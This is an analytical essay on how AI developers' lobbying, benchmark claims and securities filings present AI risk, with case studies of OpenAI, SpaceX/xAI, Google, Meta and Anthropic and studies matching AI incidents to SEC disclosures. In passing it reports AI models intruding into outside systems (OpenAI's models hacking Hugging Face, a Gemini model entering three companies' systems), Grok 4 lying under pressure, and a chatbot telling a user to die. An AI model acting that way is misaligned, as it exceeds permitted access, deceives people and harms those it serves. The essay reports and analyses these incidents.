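In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models", and proposed licences for the most capable ones. A month later TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften its draft AI Act. The company had argued in a September 2022 paper for EU officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Earlier drafts of the act suggested treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not.

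Altman could want strict rules for future models and light ones for GPT-3, which was already two years old, without contradicting himself. OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its views. But the senators heard a broad appeal for regulation, while the EU officials received objections to particular clauses. The public could not compare the two until TIME obtained the paper, nine months after OpenAI wrote it.

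A similar dispute arose in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. He said tech companies had long announced one position and paid lobbyists "to do the very opposite". A month earlier, OpenAI had publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. Monitoring and audits are different duties, so OpenAI could support one and oppose the other. Outsiders would need to see the amendments and briefing papers its lobbyists gave legislators to find out whether they undercut its public position, and companies rarely publish those documents.

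### What "AGI" was worth to OpenAI

In early January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Two weeks later, after rumours of a breakthrough, he told his followers on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it. The first statement gave no date and no test, so an investor who relied on it would struggle to show later that it was wrong. At the end of March OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion.

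The word "AGI" also had financial consequences in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the published and reported versions of the clause.

| Date | Terms | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI will license "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner | Microsoft would have no commercial rights to what came after |
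| 2023, reported in December 2024 | AGI means systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | The same |
| October 2025 | An independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI | OpenAI's revenue-share payments and some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would end |
| April 2026 | Payments continue through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032 | Nothing, on the published terms |

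The definition reported in 2024 came from documents that OpenAI had given investors. The definition in OpenAI's public charter is based on outperforming humans, not on profit. A popular product might earn $100 billion from advertising without outperforming human workers, and a system that did outperform them might lose money for years because it was expensive to run. Altman's phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" suggests that he meant the charter's definition, but an investor who had read the contract's definition could have thought he was predicting enormous profits.

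The terms announced by Microsoft (2025) gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to declare AGI, because its payments to Microsoft would have ended once an independent panel verified the claim. Press reports have put those payments at 20% of revenue, which would be $10 billion a year on revenue of $50 billion. Microsoft had the opposite interest, which explains why it would want independent verification.

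In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone. Axios reported that five months later, OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI. By then the word no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft, so using it had far fewer consequences. The models had also improved a great deal, so the timing doesn't show that the new contract made OpenAI's leaders more willing to use the word. Neither company's announcement gives the definition of AGI that the panel would have applied.

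### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and told customers that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The benchmark is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on launch day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because the foundation tested the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, for example by showing it the state of the game and passing on its moves. The foundation uses the same standard harness for every developer and treats the resulting score, 62.7% for Astra, as the figure for comparing models. The higher score came from a harness that let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing the information a model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI's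 claim of saturation is consistent only with the higher score.

The lower score is the better guide for a customer choosing between Astra and a rival, but a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's own tools may get performance closer to the higher score. The higher score makes Astra look better to customers, but it should also worry safety regulators more, because someone trying to misuse a model would give it the best tools available. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

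On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. That figure leaves out failed tasks, so the system must have completed an even smaller share of all the tasks it attempted in that range without help. The need for intervention is consistent with OpenAI's definition, but an investor who read only the headline would probably imagine a more independent system.

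The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a public essay that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This contradicted the second half of the convenient claim "very capable and well controlled". His criticism applied to every lab, including his own, which made it less damaging to OpenAI than criticism of OpenAI alone would have been.

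### Calling a model "Critical"

OpenAI's admission about Astra's hacking ability is harder to dismiss as empty talk. Its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest being "Critical". In cybersecurity, the April 2025 version reserved that level for models that could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It required safeguards for such models during development, but only before release for models at the level below, "High".

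On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version it sells to the public refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" and accepted a delay and a product that does less for paying customers. It would have kept the model at "High" if it had only wanted to minimise its apparent risk. Other motives may have contributed. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July, so a lower rating would have been hard to defend, and a false one could have broken SB 53. A "Critical" rating also signals to investors and government buyers that the model is unusually powerful. But whatever the motive, the restrictions cost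 OpenAI sales, so the rating is more credible than a claim in an essay or an interview. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI lost, because it has not published a figure.

OpenAI also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026. The reason was safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (13 September 2026). A company under less pressure from public shareholders may find it easier to hold back a model. But the delay also means OpenAI doesn't yet have to put its account of Astra into a prospectus, where the law is strictest.

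### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026 and listed its shares on 12 June, raising $75 billion. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, makes an ambitious case for the shares based on plans that it describes much more cautiously elsewhere.

| Subject | The case for buying | The warnings |
|---|---|---|
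| AI data centres in orbit | A challenge that "only we can solve at scale in the near term", with the first satellites as early as 2028 | Nobody has ever attempted to operate them, and they "may not achieve commercial viability" |
| Size of the AI market | $26.5 trillion | The estimates "may prove to be inaccurate" |
| Grok | "one of the world's most advanced frontier models" | Its output may "hallucinate, misrepresent, mislead or contain other errors" |

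Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), based on an earlier version of the prospectus, found the filing's risk section far more cautious than Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had been in public. Musk had said at Davos in January that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. The same gap appears within the prospectus, which gave shareholders both the optimism and the caution in sections with different legal purposes.

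SpaceX says AI makes up 93% of the total market it could serve, but its AI business produced only 17% of company revenue in 2025, about $3.2 billion, and had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Some of its growth will come from renting computing power to a rival, Anthropic, which agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. The value of SpaceX's AI business therefore depends less on how capable Grok is than the market estimate implies.

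SpaceX told investors that Grok had reached "frontier-level performance" on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of expert-written science questions, sooner after its first release than other leading developers had reported for their models. The claim is carefully limited to speed, so it would still be true if every rival had since overtaken Grok.

SpaceX also described Grok throughout as "truth-seeking". But xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 allowed it to deploy a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, according to the model card xAI published that month. A model could lie under pressure and still answer ordinary questions accurately, and Grok may have improved before the share sale. Still, an investor who knew the threshold would read "truth-seeking" as a description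 of xAI's aim rather than a measured property of its models.

xAI's framework also gives AI catastrophe more prominence than SpaceX's prospectus does. The framework covers the risks of a model helping with weapons of mass destruction and of people losing control of a model. Musk said in March 2024 that there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would end humanity. In the prospectus, SpaceX used "existential" for threats to a species confined to one planet, and presented AI as a way to escape those threats sooner. Its summary of principal risks covers AI regulation, chips, electricity and competition, but has no separate entry for catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The summary condenses a much longer list, so it shows only what SpaceX chose to emphasise.

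SpaceX's warnings about sexual images are more concrete. In January 2026 Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. In April Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that SpaceX had warned it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery. In its June filing, SpaceX added that it had already lost such access before, and that Ireland's data protection regulator had opened a large inquiry in February. It mentioned allegations that people had used its products to create sexualised content representing children, without conceding that they were true. Musk's denial is narrower than those allegations, since an image can sexualise a child without nudity.

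Musk told users in March, "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine," as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. SpaceX told investors in a securities filing that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried heightened risks, including nonconsensual imagery and lawsuits.

The risk section also opens with an unusual disclaimer. SpaceX wrote that its references to past events were only examples, not a representation about whether a given risk had already materialised. The disclaimer looks like a response to the Facebook and Alphabet rulings. If courts accept it, readers will learn less from whether a company writes that something "could" happen or "has" happened.

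Four days after SpaceX's listing, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that the company's filing did not mention the departure of xAI co-founders after the merger. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that the group also objected to the omission of Musk's public statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SpaceX did warn in general terms that "continued turnover" could hurt morale as it expanded the AI business. Under Section 11, a court would ask whether that warning misled buyers by leaving out the names and numbers behind it. The group's letter is only an allegation, but it shows how comparing a company's public statements with its filing can start a legal argument.

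In a letter published by Encode before the filing, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits warned prospective investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. They argued that xAI's poor safety record could become a liability for SpaceX's shareholders. The size of the offering suggests that the letter deterred few buyers.

### Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model, without the model card it usually publishes. It added a short one in April. On an earnings call on 24 April, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, told investors that the model was state of the art on many benchmarks and had entered a popular public ranking in first place.

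In its June technical report, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which the call had not covered. Google sets this threshold below the level it considers dangerous. It concluded that the model had not reached that level, but that a later version might within months. Both the call and the report described a model that had become much more capable, but investors heard about the capability first, and people interested in safety had to wait almost three months for the full results.

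Alphabet's annual reports would not have supplied the missing information. In its report for 2023, Alphabet warned shareholders that its AI tools "may negatively affect human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns", and that lawsuits or regulation could follow. Readers cannot tell from such a broad warning whether a particular Gemini model is close to a dangerous threshold. Alphabet has little legal reason to be more specific, because one model's test result is unlikely to be material to shareholders of a company whose revenue passed $400 billion in 2025.

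Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has confirmed an intrusion by one of its models. A Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test. Shareholders can check whether Alphabet's later quarterly reports mention the incident or, as in the Google+ case, repeat that its risk factors have not materially changed. An intrusion that caused little damage might not be material, but readers can't judge that without knowing what the model accessed and how long Google took to notice.

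### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made some of the most specific forecasts to investors. In January 2025 he told them that it would become possible that year to build an AI engineer with the abilities of "a good mid-level engineer". On 30 July, the day of another earnings call, he wrote in a public letter that superintelligence was "now in sight". In January 2026 he predicted that AI would start to "dramatically change the way that we work" that year.

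However, Zuckerberg has told Meta's staff that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. The remark is valuable because employees use Meta's agents themselves and would notice an exaggeration. It doesn't show that his earlier forecasts were dishonest, since people often expect too much of a technology and later say so. A stronger case for deception would have to show that, after changing his mind, he told investors the agents were on schedule. Outsiders would also need Meta's internal measurements to know how far behind the agents were.

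Meta's annual reports have long warned that the company "may not be successful in our artificial intelligence initiatives". Shareholders who read this would find it hard to claim they weren't told that agents might disappoint. But because Meta repeats the warning every year, it doesn't show when the company's chief executive began to have doubts.

The details can be just as standardised. In its report for 2023, Meta listed harmful or illegal content, accuracy, misinformation, bias, discrimination and toxicity among the risks of its AI work. SpaceX used almost the same list in the same order in 2026, but added "sycophancy" and "AI deception". Lawyers routinely borrow such wording from other companies' filings, so readers can learn more from the additions than from the rest of the list.

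Meta wrote in its February 2025 safety framework that it would stop developing a model if it found a critical risk in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons that it could not mitigate. Its warnings to investors don't convey this commitment, though shareholders could lose the return on an expensive training run if Meta stopped.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high score for the Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score came from a version tuned for conversation, which Meta had labelled as experimental in the small print, and not from the version customers could download. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it, and LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 claim, by contrast, concerned the model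 it was selling, though with different software around it.

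## Do developers exaggerate danger to obtain rules that favour them?

Critics on both the left and the right accuse AI developers of exaggerating how dangerous their models are. They think this benefits the developers in several ways, even though warnings of danger would seem to discourage customers.

### The charge

Warnings about AI's dangers can work as advertising. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that talk of existential risk has the effect of "painting AI systems as all-powerful (when in reality they're flawed)". Investors who hear that a model might one day overpower humanity may well assume that it can replace skilled workers such as accountants.

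Talk of future danger can also distract from present harm. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with cigarette companies, whose executives decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about the end of civilisation, and that they began doing so while politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, also says "the real danger is not in the future", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. She points to job losses, surveillance and concentrated power.

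The most serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

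Audits could have a similar effect on AI startups because their cost is largely fixed. A $5 million audit would cost a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion 0.01% of that revenue, but it would cost a startup with revenue of $50 million 10%. Townhall also points out that Dario Amodei called for outside audits in his September 2026 essay but did not mention product liability, which would cost a large developer more than a startup because more people use its products.

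David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of this for longer than most. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a partisan article supporting him, collects his remarks. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was calling federal testing of models a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. But in May 2025 he said that loss of control and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", and objected to how severe and how close Anthropic made them sound.

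Two prominent AI researchers think the warnings of danger are really aimed at open-source AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. After a US senator was alarmed by Anthropic's report that Chinese hackers had used Claude Code, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him in November 2025 that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun had his own interest, since Meta was giving away models that strict rules might have restricted.

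Some supporters of regulation are suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What would count as evidence?

Critics often confuse the claim that warnings help sell shares with the claim that they help win favourable laws. The first needs evidence about investors, such as a fund manager who paid more because a warning persuaded them the technology was powerful. The second needs evidence about which rules a company asked for and whom those rules would hurt. A warning could easily impress investors and still lead to laws that cost the company more than it gained.

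Neither kind of evidence would prove that a company had exaggerated, because that would require knowing how dangerous AI is. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from almost zero to well above 10%. A company can also profit from a warning it believes. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had the support of both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally when the shops were shut. An AI company could employ people with either motive, and one executive could have both.

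### Do warnings sell shares?

The timing of two papers in June 2026 made many people suspicious. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced preliminary filings for share offerings early that month. Within the same fortnight, both published warnings about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design and train their successors with little human help. They also released their most powerful models yet and offered developers free tools, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026).

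Both companies suggested ways to slow the industry down. Anthropic proposed a global system for suspending frontier development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI raised the idea of an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary", while expecting to reach its own goal of self-improving AI by March 2028.

Gary Marcus, an academic and critic of AI hype, told AFP that the talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". But he thought the companies were responding to a public backlash against AI. A company facing a backlash wants to look responsible, which is a different aim from making its product look frighteningly powerful. The timing is also less striking for OpenAI, which had sought an international authority since 2023. However, neither company gives anything up by making its proposal. The Star reported that few people expected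 Anthropic's condition to be met anytime soon.

Later that month, a reputation for danger hurt Anthropic's business. The US Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. White House officials had worried that users could get round Fable's safeguards, a concern Anthropic had dismissed. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that a group of AI experts defending the company argued that Fable was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting holes in code.

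Anthropic's defenders therefore described the model as less exceptional just when its danger was hurting sales. They may not have been speaking for the company, and they could have meant that rival models were equally dangerous. The department later lifted the restrictions. Still, the episode counts against the theory that fear increases sales, because a company preparing to list its shares had to take two of its main products off the market.

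The theory also does not easily explain why so many technology executives have played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called them overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. If fear raised demand for AI, Huang would have had more reason than almost anyone to spread it. But fear might help a company such as Anthropic, which markets itself as more careful than its competitors.

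### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Many people who warn about AI have no frontier developer to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has worked mainly in universities. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before issuing his warning in September 2026.

Townhall disputes how independent this movement is. Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, directs money to groups that amplified Coxon's post, and in 2022 Coxon received a scholarship from a foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor. The funding is a good reason to check who pays a campaign group, though a four-year-old scholarship does little to explain why Coxon would quit his job.

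Some founders were also worried before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By late 2023, when OpenAI had a successful product, he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. If fear were good for business, his warnings should have grown stronger as the business grew. But a sceptic could answer that alarm helped OpenAI recruit idealistic researchers early on, and that a calmer message later helped it sell to the public.

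### What the companies asked lawmakers for

The positions developers took on actual bills are better evidence about capture than anything they said about extinction.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed; Elon Musk supported | Governor vetoed it |
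| SB 53, California, 2025 | Mostly developers with revenue above $500 million | Supported | Asked the state to accept federal or EU commitments instead | Trade groups representing Google and Meta opposed | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Large developers | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | Investors at Andreessen Horowitz helped fund a campaign against its sponsor | Takes effect January 2027 |
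| Ten-year ban on state AI rules, Congress, 2025 | State governments | Opposed | Had asked for relief from state rules | Lobbyists for Google and Meta supported it | Senate removed it, 99 votes to 1 |

Most of the largest AI developers opposed SB 1047, and the bills mostly exempted small developers. This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the capture theory, which predicts that the largest developers will welcome rules that small ones can't afford. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed limiting transparency duties to companies with revenue of roughly $100 million or spending of roughly $1 billion a year. A startup that could not afford a $5 million audit would have fallen below both limits.

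Anthropic also tried to weaken SB 1047 before it supported the bill. It asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred, and to rely more on holding developers liable if poor safety plans contributed to a catastrophe. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic leaves liability out of its proposals, although it did so in 2026.

A subtler version of the theory remains plausible. SB 53 mostly required developers to publish the kinds of documents that Anthropic already published, so the law required little new work from Anthropic and put pressure on rivals that had disclosed less. Critics of SB 1047 feared that its liability provisions would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download, since a developer can't control what other people do with their copies. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to federal approval of models. But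 Meta made over $60 billion in profit in 2025 and can afford an audit, so the rules would give Anthropic an advantage over Meta only if they restricted open releases.

The distraction theory has some support too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risk, not discrimination or lost jobs. However, California also passed a law on companion chatbots in autumn 2025, so its legislators were able to consider both kinds of harm. Kayser-Bril's European example is weaker. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, warned of extinction from AI in September 2023 and pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later. Yet the Commission's 2021 draft had no special duties for general-purpose models, and the version agreed in December 2023 did. The companies that warned most loudly ended up with more obligations, including some that OpenAI had lobbied to avoid.

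Anthropic's opposition to the federal ban on state rules damaged it politically. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) cited unnamed sources who said the lobbying had angered White House officials, who came to see the company as an obstacle. Many Republican investors also came to regard it as politically hostile, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic προσπαθεί να φτάσει την OpenAI*, a Greek report based on CNBC's coverage. A company that cared only about keeping startups out could still have opposed the ban, because a large legal department can comply with many different state laws more easily than a small one.

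### Amodei's request to slow down together

In his September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", because antitrust law could restrict an agreement between competitors to slow down.

Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI already led the industry and could slow down whenever they liked. In his post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He thought they also had selfish reasons to slow down, since customers wanted more predictable products and a damaging cyberattack by their models could expose them to enormous lawsuits.

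Whether Sacks is right depends on what happens to a company that slows down alone. Suppose two developers would each gain 3 if both slowed down and 1 if both raced, but a developer that slowed down alone would gain 0 while its rival gained 4. Each will race whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they both slowed down. A sincere developer with these payoffs would ask for an enforceable agreement, and so would a developer that wanted a cartel.

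The terms of the agreement would therefore be more informative than the request. A waiver that let the largest developers set conditions for newcomers would suit a cartel much better than one confined to safety tests and the pace of training, with officials present and no discussion of prices. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

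OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows companies to share information about cybersecurity. But agreeing to develop products more slowly goes further than sharing information, so Amodei's caution about that part of the plan was reasonable.

The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was giving outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops inside the company. OpenAI promised the same within a day. Sacks called METR, the evaluator Amodei named, "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed its own safety threshold. The arrangement will mean more if evaluators can publish such conclusions with the evidence behind them.

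### Political retaliation

Anthropic told investors that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures", and warned of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas as possible consequences, but expected to continue its advocacy.

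Lawyers would have included a warning like this anyway, but Anthropic could cite real events. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, according to Nolan. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

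The dispute is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, so the direct loss was small, though the company warned that the dispute might also put off commercial customers. Semafor reported that most of Anthropic's fights with Washington had improved its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire. The refusal also concerned how the military could use Anthropic's models, so it is little evidence of whether the company believes its warnings of extinction.

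Warnings can also produce harsher laws than a company wants. After Coxon's resignation, members of Congress from both parties called for new rules, and AI companies feared losing all control of the politics, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have backed legislation to pause the development of AI models. A pause would stop Anthropic's research along with everyone else's, so a company that planned to gain an advantage by frightening legislators would have been taking a considerable risk.

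### Telling sincerity from strategy

Support for a law is most convincing when the law would hurt the supporter more than its rivals. Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't meet this standard, since the company already did most of what the law required. Supporting a strict limit on using AI to do AI research would come much closer to meeting it, because thezvi and others read Anthropic's prospectus as making that research the core of its business. Strict liability for catastrophic harm would also be a good test for a developer with a large share of the market.

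Spending money on a cause is another sign of sincerity, but the amount matters. Anthropic gave $20 million to the political group Public First Action, according to *Anthropic Registers AnthroPAC With FEC Amid Pentagon Dispute* (2026), from the cryptocurrency news service Whale Alert. That is about 0.025% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. Restricting GPT-6 Astra probably cost OpenAI more.

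Slowing down alone would be the most expensive way for a developer to prove that it believes its own warnings, and Anthropic has avoided promising to do it. In February 2026 it divided its safety guidelines into two columns, one for what it would do by itself and one for what it thought the whole industry should do. A developer that believed its next model was too dangerous might one day hold it back while a rival sold something similar. To get credit for this, it would have to disclose when the model was ready and how much revenue it gave up by waiting. Otherwise, outsiders could reasonably suspect that the model was late.

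## Do company filings report the AI harms that later occur?

Anyone can find a company to support the claim that developers exaggerate danger, or that they hide it. Studies of hundreds or thousands of companies are less open to cherry-picking, but most of the companies in them only use AI and don't develop it.

### The growth in warnings

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 American companies filed for the years 2020 to 2024. The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% to 43%. Only about 23% mentioned it in the section on their main business, and 26% mentioned it as a risk but not in that section.

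The researchers arrived at 43% by counting every company whose risk factors contained an AI keyword. A bank that wrote one sentence about criminals using deepfakes would count as much as a company that wrote several pages about its own models. The paper describes all of these companies as seeing AI as a material risk, but a keyword match isn't enough to show that.

The researchers also read 444 sentences from 50 companies' filings by hand, including those of the ten largest American technology companies. The companies wrote most often about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules, and about falling behind competitors. The large technology companies tended to attribute social harms to other people's misuse of AI. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous capabilities, although two of them, Alphabet and Meta, had safety frameworks covering such capabilities. Fifty companies is a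 small sample, so these results are less reliable than the keyword counts.

### Matching an incident to a filing

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies had warned about the AI harms that later occurred, which a count of warnings doesn't show. It used 9,001 AI incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, drawn from three public databases, and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies.

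One of them took place in November 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a graduate student who had asked it for help to "please die". The matching worked as follows:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the database record and the news articles it cited, and identified the company that had provided or deployed the system. In this case it was Alphabet.
2. The model assigned the incident to one of 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. It chose "exposure to toxic content".
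3. The researchers checked whether Alphabet's filings already disclosed that risk type before the incident. They did, because the annual report of January 2024 warned of "risks related to harmful content".
4. They then checked the next annual or quarterly report. In February 2025 Alphabet repeated the warning. It had added "violation of rights of publicity" to its list of AI risks, but had changed nothing about harmful content.

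The incident therefore counted as "covered", meaning the company disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not name that type of harm in any filing before or after the changes, so the incident counted as "missed".

Most incidents could not be checked against company filings. In 6,771 cases no company registered with the SEC was involved, and another 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident. Of the remaining 1,901 incidents, companies disclosed the type of risk neither before nor after in 950 cases, and both before and after in 845. They disclosed it only afterwards in 99 cases, and dropped an earlier disclosure in seven.

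The results depended heavily on the kind of harm. "System failures" are errors and malfunctions in AI systems, and attacks on them. "Representational harms" are discrimination or toxic content that affects groups of people. "Social system harms" damage the information people share, the democratic process or the distribution of power.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Missed overall | Missed in earlier years | Missed recently |
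|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 33% | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Representational harms | 203 | 60% | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 169 | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures and 2% of social system harms. A gap like this could arise by chance if companies disclosed some risks at random and had many incidents. To test that, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents a thousand times. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance of 29% of social system harms on average, compared with 1% in the real data.

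### How much a match is worth

An incident can count as "covered" even if the filing's warning was general. The researchers checked a sample of 94 covered incidents, and in 89 of them the filing described the kind of harm that occurred. But in almost half the sample, the match relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Tesla wrote about crashes involving its cars, including crashes with Autopilot engaged, while Alphabet had a specific warning for only 5 of its 27 incidents in the sample. For example, Alphabet's report mentioned "harmful content", but an investor who read that would hardly have expected a chatbot to tell a student to die.

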